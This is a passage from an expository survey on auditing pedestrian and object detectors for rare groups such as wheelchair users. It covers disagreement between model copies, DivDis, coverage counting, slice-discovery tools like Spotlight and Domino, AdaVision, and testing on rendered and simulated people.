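An auditor can also use differences between copies by running several detectors on the same pictures and examining the pictures where one marks a person and another doesn't. The auditor doesn't have to label the pictures beforehand or guess which people the detectors might miss.

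Suppose a fleet of cars records 100,000 people, of whom 90 use wheelchairs. Two detectors disagree on 1,000 of these people, including 45 of the wheelchair users. An auditor who reviews those 1,000 pictures will see 45 wheelchair users, while a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one. In practice, the auditor would also have to sort through false alarms, because detectors also disagree about objects such as lampposts.

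Baek and colleagues estimated average accuracy on new data without labels by measuring how often pairs of networks gave the same answer. They measured this agreement on both ordinary and new data. Where accuracy on new data followed a line when plotted against accuracy on ordinary data, agreement usually followed nearly the same line. They could therefore work out the line from unlabelled pictures and predict the error rate on new data to within about 2 percentage points on average. On the tumour samples, agreement fitted a line as poorly as accuracy did. Engineers can therefore treat a poor fit as a sign that accuracy on ordinary data is an unreliable guide to accuracy on the new data, though a good fit is little evidence of accuracy on rare subgroups.

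Ordinary copies may be too similar to reveal much, because networks tend to learn the simplest feature that works. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, therefore trained models to differ. Their method, DivDis, works as follows:

1. Train one network with two or more outputs, called heads, and require each head to fit the labelled training pictures.
2. At the same time, run the heads on unlabelled pictures from the place where the system will be used, and penalise them if one head's answers help to predict the other's.
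3. Sort the unlabelled pictures by how strongly the heads disagree, and have a person label the top few.
4. Keep the head that gets the most of these right.

The penalty in step 2 makes the heads' predictions statistically independent rather than opposite, because a head that always predicted the opposite on the unlabelled pictures would still be using the same feature. In the two-feature example, one head could settle near w = 1 and the other near w = 0. They would then classify wheelchair users differently, and a person would see exactly the pictures that the training data had not determined how to classify.

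Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of birds. In training, every waterbird appeared in front of water and every landbird in front of land, so bird and background predicted the label equally well. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Two ordinary copies used together scored 34.8%. Using extra labels to choose the better copy raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background. DivDis scored 82.4% with 16 extra labels. On tumour samples from a new hospital, where Miller and colleagues had found such a wide spread, it averaged 90.4%.

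DivDis did less well on a set of celebrity portraits. When engineers had enough labelled examples of each group to tune the methods, DivDis scored only 55% on its worst group, while three competing methods scored between 64% and 81% on theirs. Without those labels, DivDis did better than all three.

The number of extra labels matters more when engineers choose among many models. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared several ways to correct shortcuts. Most of the datasets in its tests had only two examples of each rare group for choosing the settings. The scores on these examples were far too high and sometimes led to the wrong settings. A model that guesses at random between two answers gets both examples right a quarter of the time, so about 25 of 100 such models would look perfect on the rare group.

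DivDis also needs unlabelled pictures that include the kinds of people who are rare in the training examples. Recordings from cars on the road could supply some, but if no wheelchair users appear in them, the method does nothing to make the heads' predictions differ for wheelchair users.

### Errors that all the models share

Two models can agree and both be wrong. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of wheelchair users. If their misses are independent, they disagree on 32% of wheelchair users and both miss 4%. If they miss the same people, they never disagree, and an auditor who checks only disagreements finds none of the 20% they miss.

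*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) gives evidence that shortcuts produce such shared errors. It tested whether agreement between models could still be used to estimate their accuracy when the training data contained a misleading correlation. The two measures matched almost perfectly without such a correlation, but when there was one, models agreed more than their accuracy would suggest, so the estimate was too high. In the poster example, every copy would learn a low w and classify a wheelchair user as background.

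Faulty labels have the same effect, because every copy is trained on labels with the same boxes missing. DivDis can't help either, because its heads must fit those labels too.

More copies help only if some of them get the case right. If half of training runs produce a detector that finds wheelchair users and the rest produce one that misses them, the chance that ten copies all behave alike is 1 in 512. But if 95% of runs produce a detector that misses them, ten copies will all miss them 60% of the time. An auditor who sees ten matching results can't tell whether the training data determine the right answer, determine the wrong one, or leave the answer open but make one much more likely.

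### Large pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

A large model pretrained on a huge number of pictures has fewer coverage gaps, but copies adapted from it can still differ. Copies of BiT, an early example, disagreed about half as often as copies of ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, but they varied more on pictures with changed contrast.

Small changes in training can still greatly affect results when engineers adapt such a model with few examples. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted a model that handles both pictures and text to object detection, using three random seeds for each dataset. Over eight datasets, the standard deviation between seeds averaged 28% of the mean score and ranged from 12% to 43%. These differences appeared on the ordinary test, so they don't meet D'Amour and colleagues' definition of underspecification, which requires equal held-out scores.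 But a comparison of two detectors, each trained once, may reflect little more than the seeds.

Large models can also rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) on pictures in which a misleading feature tends to cause errors. As the share of such pictures rose, both models did better on kinds of misleading feature absent from this training, but worse on ordinary pictures. That loss suggests that some of their accuracy on ordinary pictures came from shortcuts. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the effect may differ in size in current ones.

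Starting from the same pretrained model also makes copies of a detector more alike, which limits an audit that looks for inputs on which they disagree. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compared the visual concepts that networks had learned for recognising bird species. Average similarity was about 0.89 for two networks that started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the seed for later training, and about 0.80 for networks that started from models pretrained by different methods. The comparison covered only a few networks and measured similarity of concepts rather than errors, but it suggests that an auditor should vary the pretrained model as well as the seed. Most companies cannot afford to pretrain a large model again. Comparing detectors built on models from different developers costs far less, although those models may have learned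 from many of the same web pictures.

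## Searching test data for weak groups nobody has named, since 2019

A labelled test set records who was there, so it can reveal people whom every copy of a detector missed. Comparing the copies with each other won't reveal these people, because the outputs all match. Even with labels, it is hard to see what the missed people have in common. An engineer could look through 5,000 misses and not notice that 40 of them show someone carrying a large box.

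Two kinds of audit automate more of this search. One counts how many examples a dataset has of each combination of properties, and needs no trained model. The other, slice discovery, runs a trained model on test data and looks for subgroups that nobody has named in advance and on which the model does badly.

### Counting combinations

*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) describes a program that searches for combinations of attributes with too few examples. An attribute is a property such as light, with values such as day and night. A combination may fix some attributes and leave others open, and it is uncovered if fewer examples match it than a threshold the researchers choose. Every narrower combination within it is then uncovered too, so the program keeps its list short by reporting only the uncovered combinations whose more general versions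 all have enough examples.

Take an invented dataset of 10,000 labelled people and a threshold of 30.

| Age | Light | Mobility aid | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Day | None | 8,967 |
| Adult | Night | None | 900 |
| Adult | Day | Wheelchair | 35 |
| Adult | Night | Wheelchair | 4 |
| Child | Day | None | 80 |
| Child | Night | None | 12 |
| Child | Day | Wheelchair | 2 |
| Child | Night | Wheelchair | 0 |

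Each value on its own has enough examples, with 94 children, 916 people at night and 41 wheelchair users. Three pairs have too few: 12 children at night, 4 wheelchair users at night and 2 children in wheelchairs. The program lists these pairs. The dataset also has no children in wheelchairs at night, but the program leaves out that gap because it follows from the others.

Adding 28 children in wheelchairs at night would fill all three gaps, because each example counts towards all three pairs. Filling the gaps separately would take 18, 26 and 28 new examples, or 72 in all. Asudeh and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of additions is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. They use an approximation that repeatedly picks the combination that fills the most remaining gaps. After the 28 additions, the invented dataset would still have only 12 children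 without wheelchairs at night. That combination and three others of all three attributes would now appear on the list.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes. Each attribute can take one of its values or be left unspecified, so d attributes with c values each give (c + 1)^d combinations. The table above has 27, and ten attributes with five values each give about 60 million. The program saves time by skipping every combination narrower than a gap it has already found, but the list of gaps can still become too long to manage. Asudeh and colleagues construct a dataset with as many people as attributes, in which each person has exactly one of the attributes. With 20 people, 20 attributes and a threshold of 11, the list has 184,776 entries. Someone who knows the field also has to remove combinations that don't occur in reality.

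A low count is a reason to test a group, but it doesn't show that a model fails on that group. Asudeh and colleagues looked for low counts in the records of 6,889 criminal defendants. They found 65 gaps, which were combinations of sex, age, race or marital status with fewer than 10 records, although each value on its own had enough. To test the effect of a gap, they trained a simple model to predict who had reoffended, leaving all Hispanic women out of the training data. Its accuracy on 20 Hispanic women was below 50%, and it improved as the researchers added up to 80 others. Overall accuracy stayed at 76% throughout, so it didn't reveal the problem.

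They also tried removing two other groups, women and men of "other races". Although the model had no training examples from either group, its accuracy was 39% for the women and 59% for the men. It probably did better on the men because their records were more like everyone else's. The test groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

A threshold of about 30 is a statistical rule of thumb, and it fits this experiment, where accuracy for Hispanic women rose more slowly after about 40 examples. A neural network that learns from pictures may need far more examples. The method also depends on labels for every attribute.

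### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Unlabelled subgroups can matter even if they are common. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, a tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the drains throughout the test set and found that 80% of the patients with collapsed lungs had one.

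The researchers measured the model's AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. The model therefore did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since those with a drain were already being treated.

A second model found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones, missing about four. The radiologist had listed the types of fracture in advance and labelled each case. This method can reveal weaknesses only in the listed types. Reviewing the errors, as with the drains, can reveal an unexpected weakness, but the reviewer has to notice the pattern and may overlook a rare one.

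Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried k-means clustering, a standard way to group similar items. They clustered the X-rays using the numbers that the network computes from each one just before it gives its answer, then compared a group with many errors to one with few. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the X-rays in the high-error group showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group, so a person looking at the two groups would probably have seen the difference. The method was much less useful on bone X-rays. The model did unusually well on patients with metal implants and unusually badly on those with worn joints, but the shares of these patients differed by only 3 or 4 percentage points between the groups.

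### How Spotlight and Domino search for errors

Later tools also use the model's errors to form the groups. Like k-means, they start from embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent pictures. Each embedding is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where pictures that the network treats as similar usually lie close together.

Spotlight, which d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) introduced in *The Spotlight*, searches the tested model's own embeddings for a region where its loss is high. Each picture has a weight k, which is 1 at the centre of the region and falls to 0 at the edge. The program moves and resizes the region to maximise the weighted average

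sum of (k × loss) / sum of k

The region could then shrink to the single worst picture, so the weights must add up to at least a set minimum, 2% of the number of pictures for image models. To find the next region, the program reduces the losses of the pictures it has already found and searches again.

d'Eon and colleagues ran Spotlight on a model that guesses gender from photographs of faces. The first five regions consisted mostly of faces in profile, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The program had no labels for any of these properties. By comparison, the pictures with the highest losses formed a jumble in which it was hard to see any pattern.

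The minimum size makes Spotlight less suitable for finding rare groups of pedestrians. If wheelchair users are 0.1% of the people in a test set, they can make up at most a twentieth of the weight in a region sized at 2% of the set. An engineer looking at that region would mostly see other people. Shrinking the region to 0.1% might help, but d'Eon and colleagues found that regions near that size were too selective to show a common theme.

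Domino, a tool from Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, also tries to put the theme into words. It works in three steps:

1. Compute each picture's embedding with CLIP, a network that has learned from captioned pictures to place a picture close to text that describes it.
2. Group pictures that have similar embeddings, the same correct label and the same answer from the tested model. A setting controls how much the labels and answers count compared with the embeddings.
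3. Average the embeddings in each group, subtract the average for the whole class, and pick the closest of several thousand phrases. Without the subtraction, the best description of many groups of pedestrians might simply be "pedestrian".

To evaluate Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues set up 1,235 tests with known weak groups in photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They made some groups rare, mislabeled others, and created the rest by linking the correct answer to a misleading feature. Domino identified 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For rare groups in photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the group's name or a synonym in 35% of tests, and the right phrase was in its top ten in 57%.

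Domino thus failed to identify almost two-thirds of the weak groups, though even the rare ones made up between 1% and 10% of their class. Wheelchair users are at most 0.09% of the people in the six driving datasets that Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined. On photographs with a misleading feature, Domino's grouping method also did worse than a baseline that only sorted pictures by correct label and model answer. Eyuboglu and colleagues themselves warn that such tools could give engineers "a false sense of security".

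### Tests of the tools

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, tested four tools on models in which they had planted weaknesses. They generated pictures of simple shapes and trained models to detect squares. They mislabelled the training pictures that contained certain combinations, such as a square and a circle, so the models learned to fail on them. They did the same with photographs from MS COCO, for instance by mislabelling photographs showing both elephants and people.

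With the shapes, a tool had to find at least 80% of the pictures in a weak group. A group the tool returned counted toward this only if at least 80% of its pictures belonged to that weak group. For photographs, the researchers lowered both requirements to 50%.

| Tool | Weak groups found, shapes | Weak groups found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
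| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

Even under the easier standard, the best tool, PlaneSpot, found fewer than half of the weak groups in photographs. It may have had an advantage because the researchers built it themselves, though they tuned all four tools in the same way. The tools did worse on models with several weaknesses, often because they merged different weak groups into one. Most also did worse on narrowly defined groups, which tend to be rarer. These results are discouraging because a real pedestrian detector probably has many weaknesses, some very narrow. However, the planted weaknesses came from wrong labels, and natural coverage gaps may be easier or harder to find.

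The results are mixed partly because each kind of embedding has drawbacks. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore variation irrelevant to the task, such as differences in how a machine took the picture. If this variation still causes errors, the tested model's own embeddings may not separate the affected pictures from the rest. An outside network such as CLIP may separate them, but it may also group pictures by differences that don't affect the tested model. *CB-SLICE* (2026) makes this objection to explanations based on outside models, and instead uses models that compute recognisable concepts as an intermediate step. This ties the explanation to the model's own decisions, but it only works for models with this design.

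A group can also mislead even if its theme is obvious. Suppose a model recognises 90% of zebras that stand next to people. A tool that searches for errors may return only the other 10%, and an engineer who sees those pictures could conclude that the model always fails on such images.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often people draw such wrong conclusions. They trained a model to list the objects in photographs, and 15 computer science students each looked at 12 groups of pictures on which it had made errors. A third of the groups came from Domino, a third came from PlaneSpot, and the rest were random samples of the model's errors. For each group, the students described a kind of picture they thought the model handled poorly, such as broccoli on pizza.

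The researchers then found other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on these photographs than on that object in general. Of the descriptions based on Domino, 73% were correct, compared with 49% of those based on PlaneSpot and 35% of those based on randomly chosen errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

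Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when a group had a clear theme. When a description matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures in a group from either tool, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all groups from these tools. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

These percentages leave out 44 of the 180 descriptions because the researchers couldn't find 15 matching photographs for each. Some of the 44 may have described rare kinds of picture, which are the most relevant to unusual pedestrians. An engineer who suspects that a detector misses people with umbrellas at night would need to collect new pictures of such people to check.

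### Searching beyond the test set with people in the loop

AdaVision, introduced in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), makes this check part of the search. It draws on five billion web pictures rather than a fixed test set. The user types a description such as "stop sign", CLIP finds matching pictures, and the tested model processes them. The user then marks some of the model's answers as right or wrong, and the program looks for more pictures that fit the description and resemble the failures. A language model suggests further descriptions, based on those that have already produced many errors.

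In a study with 40 people, users found nearly twice as many failures in 15 to 20 minutes as with a version that searched by description alone. Twelve of them found at least two distinct weaknesses, compared with one person using the simpler version. Some tested Google's commercial object detector and found that it missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered in snow.

Gao and colleagues also compared descriptions from AdaVision and Domino by collecting new pictures that matched them. A large image classifier failed on 28% of the pictures for AdaVision's descriptions and on 7% or 9% for Domino's, depending on how Domino generated its text. The classifier's failure rate on its standard test was 11%, so the pictures matching Domino's descriptions were not unusually hard. Domino did well in the user study, but there the students wrote their own descriptions, whereas this comparison used Domino's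 automatic ones. The researchers excluded between a third and three-fifths of these because they were nonsensical or off-topic. The classifier was also much more accurate than the models in earlier tests, which left Domino fewer errors to group.

All of AdaVision's descriptions came from tests of this classifier, but a ResNet-50 failed on 57% of the pictures that matched them. The two models evidently share many weaknesses, which a comparison of their answers could have missed.

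Retraining the large classifier on 600 more pictures, 20 for each of 30 descriptions, largely fixed the problem, raising its accuracy on new pictures of these kinds from 73% to 91%. Its accuracy on the standard test stayed at 88%. Retraining on 600 ordinary pictures of the same objects instead raised accuracy on the difficult kinds to 83%, so roughly half of the improvement did not depend on finding the weaknesses first.

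For pedestrians, this approach depends on whether the web has suitable pictures and whether CLIP can find them. Gao and colleagues note that retrieval gets worse as descriptions become more complex, especially those involving a directional relation. A search for "a woman pushing a man in a wheelchair" could therefore also return pictures of a man pushing a woman. A still photograph also doesn't show whether someone in a wheelchair is moving backwards.

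### Language models and driving data

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) partly automates the audit by named subgroup. Safety experts first list the attributes that matter for the system. CLIP then labels the pedestrians in the test set by attributes such as age, gender, skin colour and clothing colour, and a program checks each attribute and each pair of attributes for high error rates. The study leaves out pedestrians who appear small in the picture, because neither CLIP nor a person can label them reliably.

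CLIP's labels contain many errors even for larger figures. When people checked samples of 60, they agreed that someone labelled "young" was young in 69% of cases in BDD100K, 56% in Cityscapes and 42% in the railway dataset RailSem19. Such errors can hide a weakness. Suppose a detector misses 20% of children and 5% of adults, but only 60% of the people labelled as children are children. The apparent miss rate for children is then

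0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%

Engineers who know how often the labels are wrong can correct the 14% to 20%. Gannamaneni and colleagues use a general version of this correction. They tested it on celebrity portraits with known attributes, using a classifier that often labelled people in hats as objects. For women in hats, the correction raised the estimated error rate from 38% to 61%, close to the true 69%. But for people in hats without beards, it gave 69% when the true rate was 51%. The correction assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the tested model's errors, which is often doubtful. For example, a child half hidden behind a car is hard both for CLIP to label and for a detector to find.

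On BDD100K, the worst of the top five groups contained 14% of the pedestrians. The detector's estimated error rate was 22% on this group, compared with about 6% overall. Weak groups in BDD100K and Cityscapes often involved partly hidden people, skin colour or clothing colour. These results don't show which property caused the errors, because dark clothing, for example, may be more common in pictures taken in poor light. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023) addresses this problem for pedestrians in driving data by considering what would happen if a property were different.

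The newer *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generate the properties. When prompted for what might make an object hard to detect, the model produces candidates such as "bicycle lying on the ground". The method also derives candidates from descriptions of a sample of the test pictures. A model that handles both pictures and text then scores how well each object fits each candidate, from 0 to 1. If errors become more frequent as the score rises, the method reports that candidate as a weakness. This can capture relations between objects, such as one person hiding another, which a list of separate attributes often can't.

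To test the method, Zhang and colleagues ran four detectors on about 12,000 pictures, including 3,769 from KITTI. Three computer vision researchers studied the errors and defined 21 types of failure. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these and to another 21 types for a related task. The method scored 0.73 on precision at 10, the share of its ten best matches that belonged to a type of failure, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method. However, the researchers removed every error that didn't fit one of their types before scoring. The result therefore shows how well the method recovers failures that experts had already recognised, but gives little evidence of how well it finds failures they had overlooked.

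### People who are missing from the test data

Slice discovery can only group errors a model makes on the test data. If nobody in the data moves backwards in a wheelchair, a detector can't miss such a person there, and no way of grouping its misses will reveal the weakness. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which also applies to Spotlight and Domino.

Counting combinations of attributes can reveal that a kind of pedestrian is missing from the data. In the invented dataset, the count for children in wheelchairs at night would be zero, but getting that count requires labels for age, light and mobility aids. Slice discovery can work without such labels if the data includes these pedestrians and the detector fails on enough of them to form a group. Neither method will find the gap if a kind of pedestrian is missing from both the data and the list of attributes.

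Test sets will often contain no pedestrians of a rare kind. If one in 100,000 people on the street belongs to that kind, a random test set of 10,000 people has about a 10% chance of including even one. If the detector missed that one person, the error would not stand out among hundreds of others.

Missing labels can have the same effect. If annotators skipped everyone lying on the ground, a detector's failure to find these people isn't recorded as a miss. Correct detections of them count as false alarms, so slice discovery could even report those detections as a weakness.

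Engineers can extend the search to web pictures, generated images or new recordings from cars. New recordings may show kinds of people nobody thought of, but annotators have to label the recordings before a program can look for people the detector missed. Web searches and image generators can supply rare cases much faster if a person or a language model first describes them.

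## Testing on rendered and generated people, since 2018

If a test set contains nobody who moves backwards in a wheelchair, an auditor can make pictures of such a person. One way is to use a renderer, a program that computes a picture from a three-dimensional model, a camera position and lighting. A newer way is to use a neural network that produces pictures or video from a text description or a rough layout. With a renderer, the auditor knows exactly who is in the scene and where, so nobody has to draw boxes around people afterwards. The auditor can also change one property of a person without changing the rest of the scene, which is rarely possible with street photographs.

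### Familiar objects at unfamiliar angles

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used a renderer to search for poses in which a network fails to recognise a familiar object. They bought about 100 three-dimensional models and kept the 30 most realistic: 20 vehicles and 10 other items, such as a traffic light. They placed each object on a plain background and varied six numbers, three for its position and three for its rotation. They tested Inception-v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. It recognised 83% of the renders that showed the objects from ordinary angles, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs, so the renders were realistic enough for it to recognise.

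When the researchers chose positions and rotations at random, the classifier was right only 3.09% of the time for the median object. Their summary therefore says that networks misclassify 97% of an object's possible poses. This is not the error rate a car would have on the road, because random rotation turns a school bus upside down as often as it leaves it upright. More worryingly, tipping an object by about 8 degrees from a pose the classifier had recognised could be enough to make it fail.

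The researchers then showed other networks the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence. AlexNet and ResNet-50, also trained on ImageNet, got 99.9% and 99.4% of them wrong. AlexNet also misclassified 99.7% of random poses, so these figures are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses. The test on YOLOv3, a detector trained on MS COCO, is more informative because YOLOv3 correctly labelled 81% of the poses that Inception-v3 had recognised but only 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had misclassified.

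None of the 30 models was a person. The closest was a pair of jeans, which the researchers matched to YOLOv3's "person" class. YOLOv3 correctly labelled 70% of the jeans poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified, but only 0.3% of such poses for the school bus. Results for vehicles may therefore be a poor guide to results for people.

Training on the failures helped mainly with the objects used in training. After the researchers added such renders to AlexNet's training data, its error rate on random poses of the same 30 objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but it was still 89.2% on seven other objects. A company that fills a gap with renders of one wheelchair user should therefore test the detector on figures that were not in its training data.

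### Changing several things at once

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built *3DB*, a general tool for this kind of test. The user supplies three-dimensional models and backgrounds, chooses which settings may vary, and picks a method for searching them. The program renders the scenes, runs the model being tested on them, and records where it fails.

Varying settings together can reveal failures that separate tests miss. The classifier they tested, a ResNet-18, usually recognised an orange at twice its normal size, but failed at that size in front of one brightly lit mountain scene. The tool can also test a suspected cause. The researchers noticed that the classifier did worse on a coffee mug when the inside was visible, and suspected that it relied on seeing coffee there, so they rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The classifier gave the same answer for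 every mixture from only 20.7% of the viewpoints. An engineer who suspects that carried objects cause a detector's errors could render the same pedestrian with each of a dozen different loads.

Leclerc and colleagues also checked the renders against real objects. For each object, they picked five rendered scenes the classifier had got right and five it had got wrong, recreated them in a real room and photographed them. The classifier's success or failure on the photograph matched that on the render 85% of the time. Guessing would have matched half the time, because half the chosen scenes were successes. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer, perhaps because reflections are hard to render.

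### Pedestrians in simulated scenes

Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, tested whether a detector misses construction workers who kneel, squat or bend over. They rendered 200 scenes with people in fixed places and changed only the figures. The detector found 54.6% of the figures when they stood upright, and about 17 percentage points fewer when the same figures were in poses from a library of construction site images.

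A crouching person fills a shorter box, so part of this drop could be due to size. Brandão had the same problem with children in 2019. Agarwal and colleagues separated the two effects by rescaling the figures. Among 130 people who were neither crowded nor cut off by the edge of the picture, the gap was 29 points. It was still 18 points after the researchers shrank the standing figures to the height of the posed ones, and 25 points when they enlarged the posed figures. So height does not explain all of the gap, though pose also changes a person's outline and how much of the body is visible. A second detector showed a smaller gap over all 968 people, but its results on the 130 were too uncertain to confirm a gap.

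The detector had been adapted to construction sites with only 200 pictures, so the gap may be a different size for detectors in cars. The same researchers also found a possible reason why such poses are scarce in training data. Their automatic labelling program discarded people whose joints it could not locate confidently, and four separate checks suggested that low poses passed this filter only 26% to 66% as often as other poses. Many of the discarded people may still have had usable boxes. Filming more workers would therefore fill the gap more slowly than engineers expect, and a stress test that takes its poses from the filtered library would lack some of the most unusual ones.

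In *DiverSim*, Iñiguez de Gordoa, Hormaetxea and colleagues (2025) built a street simulator that lets users set the proportions of pedestrians with different mobility aids. They rendered 1,000 pictures of a crosswalk in sunny weather, as seen from a stationary car, and used them to test YOLOv5s, a small detector trained on MS COCO. The table shows their results converted to miss rates and leaves out the smallest figures.

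| Mobility aid | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 29.1% |
| White cane | 25.8% |
| Crutches | 27.5% |
| Walking stick | 31.2% |
| Wheelchair | 48.7% |

The detector missed almost half of the wheelchair users, but did about as well on people with canes or crutches as on people with no aid. The researchers suggest that the likely causes are a shortage of wheelchair users in the training data and their lower, seated posture, but the test can't separate their effects. The researchers also don't report how many people were in each group, and the same people appear in successive pictures as they cross, so the evidence is weaker than 1,000 pictures might suggest.

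CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, includes few people with mobility aids. *X-World* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) added more because cars that collect data on real roads may rarely record them. But even thousands of simulated wheelchair users could all move forwards, while Treviranus's friend moves backwards.

### Steering towards a miss

Random sampling soon becomes inefficient as the number of settings grows. *PoseExaminer* (2023), which tests programs that estimate human poses, describes a body's posture with 63 numbers, plus ten for its shape and others for its surroundings. If each of the 63 had only two possible values, they would still give more than nine quintillion postures. Auditors therefore often use an optimiser, a program that chooses the next scene based on the results so far.

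Suppose a detector gives a rendered person who is bending forward by 40 degrees a confidence score of 0.62. The optimiser renders the same person at 39 and 41 degrees, and the scores are 0.64 and 0.60. It then estimates how quickly the score changes:

slope = (0.60 − 0.64) / (41 − 39) = −0.02 per degree

Because the slope is negative, bending further lowers the score, so the optimiser increases the angle and repeats the calculation. It adjusts every other setting in the same way until the score falls below the threshold and the detector misses the person.

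Alcorn and colleagues used this method to find poses in which a classifier would mistake an object for a particular wrong one. It succeeded in 92% of attempts for the median pair of object and wrong label, against 78% for a random search. Following a slope can also fail, because the score may fall at first and then rise again before it reaches the threshold.

Genetic algorithms keep the scenes that come closest to causing a failure, combine their settings, make small random changes and test the results, all without computing gradients. *ISS-Scenario* (2024) tested two complete driving systems in CARLA with a genetic algorithm that varied the speed of another road user and the distances at which the encounter began. The algorithm found more collisions than random sampling did.

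An optimiser can find a combination that nobody suspected, such as a bent posture that causes detection errors only in front of a hedge. But it can search only the settings the simulator has. If the simulator has no setting for which way a wheelchair user faces, the optimiser cannot produce one who travels backwards.

### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

The number of failures an optimiser finds depends on how well it searches. Suppose a detector misses everyone who is bent double at night, and one pedestrian in 10,000 fits that description. An auditor who simulated 1,000 encounters in the proportions found on the street would have about a 10% chance of including even one such person. An optimiser that has found the weakness might produce 500 misses in 1,000 scenes with the same detector. Missing these people adds 0.01 percentage points to the detector's miss rate on the street.

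The overall miss rate is an average of the miss rates for each kind of pedestrian, weighted by that kind's share of the people on the street. A simulator can help estimate the separate miss rates if its pictures are realistic and the auditor samples scenes with each kind of pedestrian without favouring scenes where the detector is likely to fail. The auditor still has to estimate the shares from data collected on real streets.

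Simulated traffic is not a good substitute for counting people on real roads, because the results depend on how the simulated pedestrians behave. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) compared two programs that control pedestrians crossing a road in CARLA. With CARLA's own program, 23.3% of crossings ended in a collision. With a new program based on human behaviour, 7.5% did, which is still higher than in real traffic.

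Generated video has similar problems. *DriveOddsBench* (2026) tested networks that continue a driving scene from its opening moments. It compared several generated continuations with what really happened, on measures including the distance to the vehicle ahead and how far the camera car moved. If a network generated events at realistic rates, the real value should fall outside the range of generated values in about 12% of cases. For all but one network, it fell outside that range in 20% to 83% of cases within 0.4 seconds. These measurements concern vehicles, but they are a reason to doubt that such networks would generate rare pedestrians at realistic rates.

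A simulated failure may be hard to reproduce. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) warns that CARLA can behave differently in two runs with identical settings, partly because pedestrians move at random. Auditors should therefore save a recording of each failure as well as its settings.

### Misses caused by the artificial picture

A detector may miss a rendered wheelchair user because of how the image was rendered, yet easily detect a real one. Iñiguez de Gordoa and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures differ from the photographs used to train the detector. In their test, the detector also missed 29% of people with no mobility aid, although some of these were partly hidden.

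The usual precaution is to compare unusual and ordinary people in the same artificial scenes, which should prevent gaps caused by flaws that affect everyone equally, but some flaws may affect some figures more than others. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by replacing their original human figures with new ones, standing in the same places. The share that the detector found rose by about 17 percentage points, then fell by as much when the new figures changed pose. Comparing the original figures standing with the new figures kneeling would therefore have shown almost no effect of pose. Similarly, a badly made wheelchair model could produce a gap like the one in the *DiverSim* test. An auditor can reduce this risk by using several models of wheelchairs and people and checking that the gap appears with all of them.

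Another approach is to train the detector briefly on simulated pictures before testing it, which makes it less likely to fail merely because a picture is artificial. *RESFL* (2025) did this with CARLA scenes in clear weather, then compared results by skin tone. However, the auditor is then testing a different detector from the one that will go into the car, and the extra training may have removed some of the original's weaknesses.

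Comparing renders with photographs is a more direct check. Alcorn and colleagues paired 56 photographs with renders that copied the object's pose and background, and the classifier's top prediction was the same for 71% of the pairs. They also rendered the poses from 150 photographs that the classifier had misclassified. It failed on 98.3% of the renders when the photograph showed an unusual view, but got about 45% right when the photograph looked ordinary. Renders can therefore hide real failures as well as create false ones, which fits the concern raised in the ObjectNet paper that rendered objects are too easy.

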